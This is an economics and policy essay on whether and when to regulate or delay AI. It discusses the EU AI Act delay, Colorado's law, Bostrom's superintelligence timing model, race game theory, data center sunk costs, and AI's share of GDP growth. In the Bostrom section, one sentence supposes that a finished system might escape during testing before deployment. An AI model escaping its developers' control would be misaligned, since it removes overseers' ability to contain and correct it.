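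Two of the best-known AI laws nevertheless changed within about two years. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. One reason was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The rules will now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). The change took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

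Colorado went further and in 2024 became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The state postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, but the law never took effect.

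xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act, and on April 24, 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's side. Three days later a judge froze enforcement. The legislature then passed a narrower law by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel. The new law drops the requirements for risk management and impact assessments, but companies must tell people when AI plays a material part in an important decision about them, explain bad outcomes and offer human review, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

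Executive measures can be reversed even faster. Under President Joe Biden, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies building the most advanced models to report their safety tests to the government. Winter and Bullock estimated that this would take about one email every few months from each of roughly five companies. The government abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

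These cases weaken the claim that AI rules are hard to undo. In Europe and Colorado, lawmakers changed the rules before the main requirements applied, so companies avoided much of the cost of complying, though they couldn't recover what they had already spent on preparing. The cases don't show that governments revise rules when they learn how dangerous a technology is, as Pindyck's model assumes. Colorado's first law was removed because of industry pressure and a lawsuit, before anyone could find out whether it would have reduced discrimination. A rule that companies can remove this way may disappear even if the harm proves real.

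The two laws also had unusually powerful opponents. State lawmakers enacted almost 150 AI bills in 2025 alone (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*), and an obscure mistake in one of them could last for years because nobody bothers to fix it.

A sunset clause, under which a law or agency expires unless lawmakers renew it, is meant to solve that problem. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, that several states later repealed or replaced their sunset laws, and that the evidence on such laws is mixed. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared the 50 states and found that sunset provisions reduced regulation more than other kinds of review did.

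The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a study by Ryan Quandt, who works there, that linked sunset laws for agencies to a 27 to 60 percent rise in economic output per person. That is implausibly large for a procedural reform, and output doesn't measure how often bad rules lapse. The study is more useful on design. In Tennessee, an agency's rule expires within a year unless the legislature renews it, so inaction ends the rule. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen, who studied laws passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, favors temporary legislation as the norm in some fields, though he warns that it has a political dark side.

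Temporary rules offer a third choice in the $60 million example. Suppose a one-year rule would cost $10 million and prevent all the harm during that year. The government could pass it now and decide on the permanent rule later, with full knowledge. That plan is worth about $31 million, twice as much as passing the permanent rule today. It also beats doing nothing for a year if the expected harm in that year is more than $10 million, a much lower threshold than $26 million.

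### Whether the power to regulate will last

Waiting is worthwhile only if the government can still act afterward. By then the AI industry will probably be richer and have more employees, customers and lobbyists. Investment also creates interests opposed to stopping, as discussed in a later section.

In the example, waiting is worth $41 million if the government is sure to keep its power to regulate, and acting now is worth $15 million. If the year of waiting does no harm, waiting remains better unless the chance of losing that power is above about 63 percent. If the year is expected to do $10 million of lasting harm, that threshold falls to about 39 percent.

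The relevant risk is that the government loses the power to regulate if the product proves harmful, since only then would it want to use that power. Visible harm tends to make rules easier to pass. The European amendments that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI that undresses people in photographs, after a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. American states have also kept legislating, considering more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the year before, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. But Colorado's retreat is evidence on the other side, and a harm that is hard to see may never create enough pressure to overcome a large industry's opposition.

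Winter and Bullock worry more about government competence. A government needs years to hire experts, set up secure testing and give agencies suitable legal powers. One that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late to respond in a measured way, and may overreact. They recommend avoiding heavy rules for now while requiring companies to report on their most advanced models, protecting whistleblowers and paying for independent tests.

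They would have governments spend almost without limit on such preparations, even on a measure with a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. That follows only if AI might soon change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But the reporting requirements are cheap enough to justify without that assumption, and they would supply the information that makes waiting worthwhile. Rinehart has reason to support at least some of them, since he thinks detection is very important.

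Lawmakers could also pass a rule now that takes effect only after a specific event, such as a test showing that a model can help build a biological weapon. Companies would pay little until then, and the government would not need to win a new vote in the middle of a crisis. But opponents of Colorado's first law had two years between its signing and its planned start, and they used the time to get rid of it. Opponents of a rule with a trigger would have the same opportunity, perhaps for much longer.

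## The case that delay is itself irreversible

Delay can do irreversible harm, although the arguments for waiting are based on the assumption that it keeps every option open. A patient who dies in March can't use a cure that arrives in June, and a company that waits for news may find that a competitor has already signed its customers. Such losses can outweigh the value of the information gained by waiting.

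### Lives lost while waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will soon die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks safe superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the aging that kill most of them.

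He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, the average would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching now then gives people more years on average if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

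which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Few people propose never building it. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, seem to favor building it eventually. The practical question is how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. The next table gives the delay that maximizes the average remaining life of people alive today, assuming safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year.

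| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model behind the eight-month figure, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die in each year of waiting. If the risk is 20 percent, each of them has lost an 80 percent chance of a very long life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while the risk falls by at least about 2 percentage points a year. A 20 percent risk that shrinks by a tenth each year falls by 2 points in the first year and by less after that, so waiting soon stops being worthwhile.

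Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 percent is too high for a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75 percent of the world's population each year. Bostrom gets 2.5 percent by giving everyone the same chance of dying each year and setting it so that the average person lives another 40 years. This overstates deaths in the near term, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.75 percent, the same calculation gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. That is somewhat too long, because today's population would die faster as it aged, but the correction greatly strengthens the case for a delay of a few years. It also helps explain why Carlsmith, who used the actual death rate, thought a year's delay could be worthwhile for a much smaller reduction in risk.

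The results also depend on other assumptions. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay in the table is zero. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay returns to zero.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers when to pause. Researchers may learn fastest once they have the finished system to test, so Bostrom favors developing it quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This plan assumes that a finished system does little harm before deployment, which would be false if it could escape during testing. It also depends on how productive research is during a pause, which a later section examines.

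Bostrom's reasoning implies that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. The statistician Olle Häggström is 58, but in *Full Speed Ahead* he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. A faster launch offers little hope of a longer life to someone who expects that.

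### People who are not yet born

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and he says a full assessment would have to consider more. Including later generations can reverse the conclusion. If a good future would last 10,000 years, a ten-year delay would shorten it by 0.1 percent, so the delay would be worthwhile if it made that future even 0.1 percentage points more likely. By contrast, Bostrom's model implies that 22 percent of people alive today would die during those ten years.

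Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

One defense of Bostrom's approach, from the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and relatively little even to people in other countries today. That is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't show that governments are right to ignore later generations. Anyone who gives those generations even a small weight has a strong reason to accept a delay, provided it makes a catastrophe less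 likely.

### Would the same argument have delayed the industrial revolution?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects that the argument from option value would also justify delays that he thinks would have been mistakes. Nearly every large change is hard to reverse, so a rule of delaying such changes to keep options open would have meant delaying the industrial revolution in the 18th century, along with a great deal of social and moral progress.

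This is a good objection to anyone who argues from irreversibility alone, but option value also requires that people learn something useful during the delay. Britons who put off building steam engines in 1780 would probably have learned little about the climate of 2026, and they would have remained poor. AI researchers, by contrast, can test existing models for dangerous behavior and use what they find to improve the next ones. If a delay would have given people in 1780 equally useful knowledge, it might have been wise. The fact that industrialization turned out well doesn't show that caution would have been unreasonable beforehand.

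Barnett's example still means that people who want to delay AI need to say what researchers would learn, how soon, and what anyone would do differently as a result.

### When a rival may act first

In the data center example, waiting a year was worth about $45 million and building now was worth $20 million. Suppose a rival might take the opportunity during that year and leave the company with nothing. Waiting is still better if the chance of that is below about 56 percent, since a 44 percent chance of keeping $45 million is worth about $20 million.

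To value waiting, the company should use the chance of losing the opportunity if demand proves strong, because it wouldn't build if demand were weak. That chance may be high, since strong demand also attracts rivals. But if the company could still build a center worth $160 million after a rival had entered, waiting would be worth about $27 million even if the rival were certain to enter.

Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that second place is worth nothing. If he is right, and China is likely to win while America waits, waiting has little value for America, however much it would learn. The economist David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that two rivals may both rush even if they expect rushing to do them more harm than good.

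### Why a larger catastrophe may not slow a race

Tan's model has two players, such as the United States and China, and each can deploy artificial general intelligence first. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe, which makes it worth *V* in total. The second player gets a share *S* of that value and the first gets the rest. If the system is unsafe, each player suffers a loss of *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are

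first player: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second player: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines. When a player subtracts one from the other to decide whether to go first, it cancels out. Going first is better whenever

*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π],

and *D* doesn't appear in that condition at all.

Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, a safe system is worth $5 trillion, the second player gets nothing, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. The next table gives each choice's expected payoff for two sizes of catastrophe.

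| What happens | Catastrophe costs each player $20 trillion | Catastrophe costs each player $40 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| The player deploys first | −$1 trillion | −$5 trillion |
| The rival deploys first | −$4 trillion | −$8 trillion |
| Nobody deploys | $0 | $0 |

Going first is $3 trillion better than letting the rival go first, however large the catastrophe. Each player therefore hurries to deploy a system it expects to lose money on. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With the smaller catastrophe, the region runs from $1.25 trillion, where going first becomes better than coming second, to $6.25 trillion, where deployment becomes worthwhile in itself. The upper limit rises to $11.25 trillion with the larger catastrophe.

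The race gets worse if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent. With the smaller catastrophe, going first prevents an expected loss of $2 trillion, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if there were no prize. A larger catastrophe would make it hurry more. Both players may reason this way, although they can't both have the safer system.

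Tan concludes that a limited disaster would do little to slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. The events of 2026 only partly support that prediction. After the Hugging Face attack, the biggest laboratories backed a slower pace, but Trump, citing the race with China, did not require it.

### Making it worthwhile to wait again

Tan proposes two remedies. One is a financial penalty that only the player who deploys an unsafe system would pay, so it doesn't cancel out. To make a player as cautious as someone who cared about both sides' losses, the penalty would have to equal twice *D*, or $40 trillion in the example with the smaller catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could put up that much, but a smaller penalty would still help. A $5 trillion penalty would double the prize needed to make going first attractive, from $1.25 trillion to $2.5 trillion.

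Tan would have developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, because nobody could collect the money after human extinction. A government could impose this on companies in its own country. Imposing it on the United States and China would be much harder, because no authority stands above both.

The other remedy is to share the prize. If each side were sure to get half, neither would gain anything by going first. In the example, a 44 percent share for the second player would be enough to remove the suicide region and make both players as cautious as society would want. A 25 percent share would have the same effect as the $5 trillion penalty. The players could share the prize through a treaty or a "windfall clause", a promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. But the winning country would have to keep its promise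 when perhaps nobody else was strong enough to enforce it.

### When rivals wait together

Competition can lead firms to delay rather than rush. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2002) modeled two firms that can each start an expensive research project to win the same patent. The patent's value changes at random. A project may take years to succeed, so a firm that starts second can still win. Once one firm starts, the other has less reason to wait and soon follows. Each firm knows that starting would set off a race, so both may hold back.

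Suppose the interest rate is 4 percent, the patent's value has no upward trend, and a project, once started, has a 4 percent chance of success each year. If the volatility of the patent's value is 20 percent, one firm rushes to start when the patent is worth about 2.5 times the cost of the project, whereas a firm without a rival would wait until it was worth 4 times the cost. If greater uncertainty raises the volatility to 40 percent, both firms instead do best by waiting until the patent is worth about 11 times the cost, whereas a firm without a rival would start at 7.5 times. But if the chance of success is 20 percent each year, the rush returns even at the higher volatility.

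So companies may hold back when they think a breakthrough would take decades, and rush when they think it is close. AI companies increasingly think it is close, and their spending looks much more like rushing than waiting together. Weeds's result shows that uncertainty and competition together do not necessarily destroy the value of waiting, especially if the first to start is far from certain to win, but it doesn't show that AI companies will slow down by themselves.

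### How far Tan's assumptions hold

Tan's result depends heavily on the second player getting almost nothing. Bostrom says the leading AI developer is currently only a few months ahead, and the companies trailing it still have customers. Tan expects this to change once AI can improve itself, because the winner's lead would then grow too fast for anyone to catch up, but nobody knows whether that will happen.

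A country can also make coming second less harmful without its rival's consent. Frelinger and Mueller argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, for example by building defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. A country that could survive coming second would have less reason to deploy an unsafe system to come first.

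Tan also assumes that both players would suffer equally from a catastrophe, but the result holds even if their losses differ, as long as each country would lose the same amount whether it deployed first or second. The result changes if the country that deploys would suffer more. An extra $5 trillion of damage in the country that built a failed system would have the same effect as a $5 trillion penalty. Fear of a local disaster, such as a power failure or a wave of lawsuits, can therefore slow a race more than fear of human extinction.

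The most important assumption is that holding back wouldn't reduce the total risk, because the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. If both countries' systems were deployed, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 36 percent. If one country held back, the risk would fall to 20 percent, so the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

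The chance that the rival holds back also matters. In the example with the smaller catastrophe, deploying first has an expected loss of $1 trillion. Waiting has an expected loss of $4 trillion if the rival deploys and none if it doesn't, so waiting is better if the chance that the rival deploys is below 25 percent. With the larger catastrophe, that threshold rises to about 63 percent. A greater danger therefore strengthens the case for waiting, unless the rival is certain to deploy.

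### When both sides can hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the choice two countries face before a race begins. Each decides whether to develop AI at a normal pace or to accelerate and spend less effort on reducing risk. The first to succeed gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c* from the added danger.

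When its rival is going at the normal pace, a country gains nothing by accelerating alone if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. Its expected gain from accelerating is 20 percent of the 80-point difference between first and second place, or 16. If the expected harm from the added danger is more than 16, both countries can safely keep to the normal pace, even if that harm is less than the full value of winning.

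If the danger is smaller than that, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If it is larger, they have a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, because each country wants to hold back if the other does but to accelerate if the other accelerates. When the other accelerates, the danger is already present, so it cancels out of the country's decision, as in Tan's model. The two papers therefore agree more than they seem to. Tan describes what happens when a country assumes its rival will accelerate, and Abraham and colleagues show that a country doesn't always have to make that assumption.

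*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a simpler test. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, an agreement not to build superintelligence can be stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country that is sure its rival will hold back can't lose by holding back too. Fear of losing matters only if the country doubts its rival's restraint.

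Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also treat the race as a problem of trust. They argue that the usual reason for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it could provoke a war between great powers, because neither could accept the other winning.

A stable outcome isn't necessarily a likely one, though. The model by Abraham and colleagues assumes that both countries agree about the danger, but Trump calls the worst of it a hoax. Each country would also need a way to check that the other was keeping to the normal pace. Tan warns that such checks could backfire near the end of a race, because a country that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine inspections with an agreement to share the prize.

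## The case for finishing what has been started

Suppose the company in the earlier example starts its $100 million data center without waiting for news about demand. After spending $70 million, it learns that the finished center will be worth only $40 million. Nobody would start such a project today, since it would lose $60 million. But the company has only $30 million left to pay, and finishing will bring in $10 million more than that. If nobody would buy the unfinished site, walking away brings in nothing, so the company should finish.

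This answer follows from the completion rule given earlier, which is to finish if the benefit still to come (*B*) minus the cost still to pay (*C*) exceeds the salvage value (*S*). To derive it, write *K* for what the company has already spent. The company's final result is

*B* − *C* − *K* if it finishes

*S* − *K* if it stops.

*K* appears in both lines, so it cancels out when the company compares them. In the example, the company loses $60 million if it finishes and $70 million if it walks away, so finishing is the better choice even though the project loses money overall.

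The company should instead sell if another firm would pay a modest $12 million for the site, because it would then lose $58 million rather than $60 million. The next table shows how the choice changes as construction proceeds, assuming that the finished center is worth $40 million and that a buyer would always pay 20 percent of what the company has spent.

| Already spent | Gain from finishing | Gain from selling | Better choice |
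|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$60 million | $0 | Don't start |
| $30 million | −$30 million | $6 million | Sell |
| $60 million | $0 | $12 million | Sell |
| $70 million | $10 million | $14 million | Sell |
| $80 million | $20 million | $16 million | Finish |
| $90 million | $30 million | $18 million | Finish |

Finishing becomes the better choice once the company has spent $75 million. If the site had no resale value, the threshold would be $60 million. If buyers would pay 40 percent, finishing would never be the better choice, because the company could sell the site for more than it would gain by finishing. The case for finishing therefore depends heavily on the resale value of chips and buildings, which a later section examines.

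### Harm to the neighbors

Now suppose the site has no resale value, but the finished center would do $15 million of harm to other people, for example by raising their electricity bills. The owner would still gain $10 million by finishing, but the public as a whole, including the owner, would lose $5 million. A government that counts everyone's interests would therefore want the company to stop.

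Harm can also be sunk. If $9 million of the $15 million in harm comes from clearing a wood that is already gone and can't be restored, stopping would avoid only $6 million, and finishing is worth $4 million to the public. Lost farmland is therefore a better argument against the next data center than against a half-built one. Higher electricity bills are a good argument against both, because a data center uses little power until it opens.

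Stopping may not be the cheapest way to prevent the harm. If the company could spare its neighbors the whole $15 million by spending $6 million on its own power supply, finishing would again be worth $4 million. In February 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power source, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

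### Starting early to settle the matter

Anyone who understands the completion rule can take advantage of it. Suppose a data center would cost $100 million and bring its owner $110 million, but would do $30 million of harm to the surrounding county. After subtracting the harm, it is worth $80 million, which is $20 million less than it would cost, so a county that decided before construction would refuse it.

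If the company spends $30 million on foundations and equipment before the county decides, only $70 million remains to be paid. Finishing is now worth $10 million, so a county that weighs future costs and benefits correctly will approve a project that it should have refused before the spending began. The company loses $30 million if the county says no, so starting early is worth the risk only if the chance of approval is above 75 percent.

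The county could announce that it will ignore anything a company spends before getting permission, but this threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would forfeit $10 million in benefits. A law that forbids any work before approval is more convincing. The important decision comes before the first large payment, and a public hearing held when a data center is half built is too late to decide whether to start it.

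Politicians can use durable projects to influence what their successors do. In *Politics and the Choice of Durability* (1989), the economist Amihai Glazer explained why a majority that cannot bind future voters may choose projects that last longer than they should. Suppose a facility that lasts one term of office costs $10 million, and one that lasts two terms costs $25 million. A government sure of reelection would buy the cheaper one twice, for $20 million. But a government may buy the durable one if it expects to lose to opponents who would keep using an old facility but never pay for a new one. The extra $15 million is worth paying if the government values the second term's service at, say, $18 million.

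An administration that favors data centers likewise has a reason to get as many as possible under construction quickly when its opponents have just won Congress. The Trump administration may not be acting for this reason, since it wanted rapid building long before the election.

In *Policy Persistence* (1999), Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris described how people respond to a policy by investing in ways that let them benefit from it, which makes them willing to pay more to keep it. Suppose a company would earn $20 million from a data center in a state that offers a tax break, nothing from it without the tax break, and $15 million from a site in another state. Before building, the company gains only $5 million from the tax break, so it will spend at most $5 million lobbying for it. After building, it can't move, and losing the tax break would cost it $20 million, so it will spend up to four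 times as much on lobbying to keep it.

This probably makes tax breaks for data centers hard to repeal, but local workers may be weak defenders of them. The American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, counted nearly 2,800 American data centers announced or under construction and expected them to create 4.7 million temporary jobs but only about 700,000 permanent ones. Workers' support should therefore be strongest during construction and fade afterward. Residents who think a data center has raised their bills have a lasting reason to oppose it. In the November 2026 elections, voters backed ballot measures limiting construction, so the investment had evidently created opponents as well as defenders.

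### Contracts, debts and jobs

Past spending is not part of the completion rule, but a past promise can still raise the cost of stopping. When the company could sell its site for $12 million, selling was $2 million better than finishing. But if stopping also meant paying its contractors a $5 million cancellation fee, selling would leave the company with only $7 million, and finishing would be better.

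For the public, much of that fee is a transfer, because the contractors gain what the company loses. It is a cost to society only to the extent that the contractors have lost something, such as equipment they made to order and can't sell elsewhere. A contract can therefore make finishing right for the owner without making it right for everyone. The same is true of the $3 trillion or more that the big technology firms have pledged to spend.

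Debt is different because the company owes the money whether it finishes or not. Debt may even stop a project that is worth finishing. Suppose the company owes $50 million, secured only on the data center. Finishing costs $30 million and creates a center worth $40 million. The lenders would take all $40 million, so the owner has no reason to pay the $30 million. Economists call this debt overhang. The lenders could solve it by forgiving part of the loan or paying for the work themselves.

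Debt matters more to the public when one default causes others. In the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, Josh Bivens compares the stock market crash of 2001 with the financial crisis of 2008. The damage in 2001 was largely limited to shareholders' losses, but when house prices collapsed before the 2008 crisis, homeowners defaulted on loans against their houses and the losses spread through the banks. Early in 2026 Bivens saw little danger of a repeat of 2008 because companies were paying for most of the AI buildout from profits. That is less reassuring now because, on Fitzgerald's figures, four of the largest builders have about 70 percent less cash left after capital spending than they did a year earlier.

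Lost jobs are an extra cost of stopping only if workers can't find other jobs quickly. An electrician's wages are part of the cost of finishing, and if the company stops, she can work on something else. She is unlikely to have trouble finding work when one site closes in a busy economy, but much more likely to when hundreds close at once.

### Would stopping AI halt the economy?

David Sacks applied this argument to the whole country in November 2025, when he was still Trump's AI czar. He cited a newspaper report that AI investment accounted for nearly half of American economic growth in the first half of that year. He wrote that a reversal would risk a recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards", according to Asianet Newsable. He added that he opposed bailouts for AI companies.

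By May 2026 Sacks had gone further, writing that AI was responsible for 75 percent of growth in the first quarter and that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". Because he was warning about future losses, this is a legitimate kind of argument for continuing and not the sunk-cost fallacy. Its strength depends on the size of those losses.

Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, traced the 75 percent figure to official data. Investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development accounted for 1.52 of the 2 percentage points of growth. Those categories are much broader than AI and include a hospital's new computers and a drug company's research.

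The figure also leaves out imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 as an import, because nobody in America produced the chip. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth, which the government had by then revised to 2.1 percent. Net imports of computers and parts alone had subtracted 0.45 points.

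Estimates for other periods vary just as widely. Fortune (2026) quoted an economist at the consultancy Pantheon who put the contribution of AI-related sectors at 0.3 points in the first three quarters of 2025. James Knightley of the bank ING found that technology investment accounted for 44 to 50 percent of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports.

| Period | Estimate | Share of growth |
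|---|---|---|
| First three quarters of 2025 | Pantheon, AI-related sectors | 12% |
| First quarter of 2026 | Official categories that Bove added up, before subtracting imports | 76% |
| First quarter of 2026 | Federal Reserve economists, after subtracting imports | 35% |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | ING, technology investment before subtracting imports | 44–50% |

A share of growth is a misleading number because the shares can add up to far more than 100 percent. In the first quarter, consumer spending added 1.08 percentage points to growth. Federal spending added 0.56 as it recovered from a government shutdown, according to CEPR's *Five Big Takeaways from the First Quarter GDP Report*. Together with Sacks's categories, that makes 158 percent of growth, and imports and other subtractions bring the total back down to 100. A defender of federal spending could have said, with equal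 justification, that it produced more than a quarter of the country's growth.

Economic growth has since sped up, from an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter to 4.3 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, credited the improvement to the AI buildout, software and consumer spending. But imports also rose faster than in the second quarter. The economist James Hamilton had already pointed out in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment's net contribution was smaller than it looked because so much of the money went abroad.

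### How large the fall could be

A contribution to growth measures how much spending has risen. If AI investment had stayed level in the first quarter, the economy would still have grown by about 1.4 percent on the Federal Reserve economists' estimate, which is slow growth but not a recession.

If the investment stopped altogether, the loss would be larger than any of these contributions. Fortune cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would be about 2 percent of American output in 2026. Bivens thinks a third or more of the equipment could be imported. If the share is a third, stopping would directly reduce output by about 1.3 percent.

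Falling share prices would add to that by reducing consumer spending. Share prices in early 2026 were about 40 times company earnings. Bivens calculated that a return to 30 times earnings, which is closer to normal, would cost households about $10 trillion. People typically cut their spending by about 2 cents for each dollar they lose in the stock market, so consumption would fall by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of output. He thought this would probably not cause a recession in an otherwise healthy economy. But he estimated that the combined loss would be close to 1 percent of output if the recent increase in AI investment vanished quickly at the same time, which might be enough to cause one.

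Other evidence also suggests that share prices matter. A 2026 study by Bigot and Espic, described in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, attributed about half of 2025's 2 percent growth in consumption to rising wealth. Consumption is about two-thirds of the economy, so this wealth-driven growth equals roughly 0.7 percent of output, although not all of the new wealth came from AI.

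A complete stop together with a stock market fall of this size would therefore reduce output by about 2 percent, before any knock-on effects. For comparison, the economy shrank by about 4 percent in the recession of 2007–2009. So Sacks was right in November 2025 that a sudden reversal would risk a recession, but his later claim that stopping AI would halt the economy was greatly exaggerated.

Even the risk of recession doesn't show that building should continue. Spending $30 million to finish a data center adds to measured output even if the center proves useless, but under the completion rule that spending is a cost. It becomes a benefit only if the workers and materials would otherwise be idle, and the evidence on whether they would be is mixed. American employers added only 156,000 jobs in all of 2025, which suggests that laid-off builders might struggle to find work. But consumer prices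 rose 3.8 percent in the year to October 2026, and Brown thought the strong economy gave the Federal Reserve more room to raise interest rates. When the central bank is trying to restrain spending, it can offset part of a fall in AI investment by keeping rates lower than it otherwise would. Bivens recommends being ready to cut rates and give poorer families more help.

Few proposals would stop AI progress altogether, either. During a pause in training stronger models, companies could still sell the models they have and build data centers to run them, though investors might spend less if they expected less from future models. Sacks has told worried laboratories to slow down voluntarily, so he can't have thought that every slowdown would be ruinous. A voluntary slowdown would presumably do as much economic damage as an equal compulsory one.

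His argument also gets stronger with every year of building, because the economy loses more when a larger boom ends. Anyone who thinks the country may someday need to stop should therefore prefer slower growth in AI spending now. If spending later has to fall, a gradual decline gives workers and investors time to move elsewhere.

### Would a national moratorium stop work already underway?

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act is the bill closest to what Sacks fears. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 4214 in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June as H.R. 9442, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) describes it as a pause on new data centers, and the bill's official title also mentions only new ones.

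Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the construction or upgrading of "new or existing" AI data centers "may not commence or proceed". The word "proceed" covers work already underway, and the bill has no exemption for half-built sites, so a company that has spent $70 million on a data center and needs another $30 million to finish it would have to stop. A half-built data center is still new, and the main clause also mentions existing ones, so the title is weak evidence that Congress meant only future projects.

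The moratorium would apply to any data center that develops or runs AI models at scale, and to most other large centers with powerful or liquid-cooled equipment. Since the definition includes server racks, replacing old chips with better ones might count as a forbidden upgrade. Companies could keep running existing centers and training models in them, although *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) calls the measure a reasonable pause to AI development.

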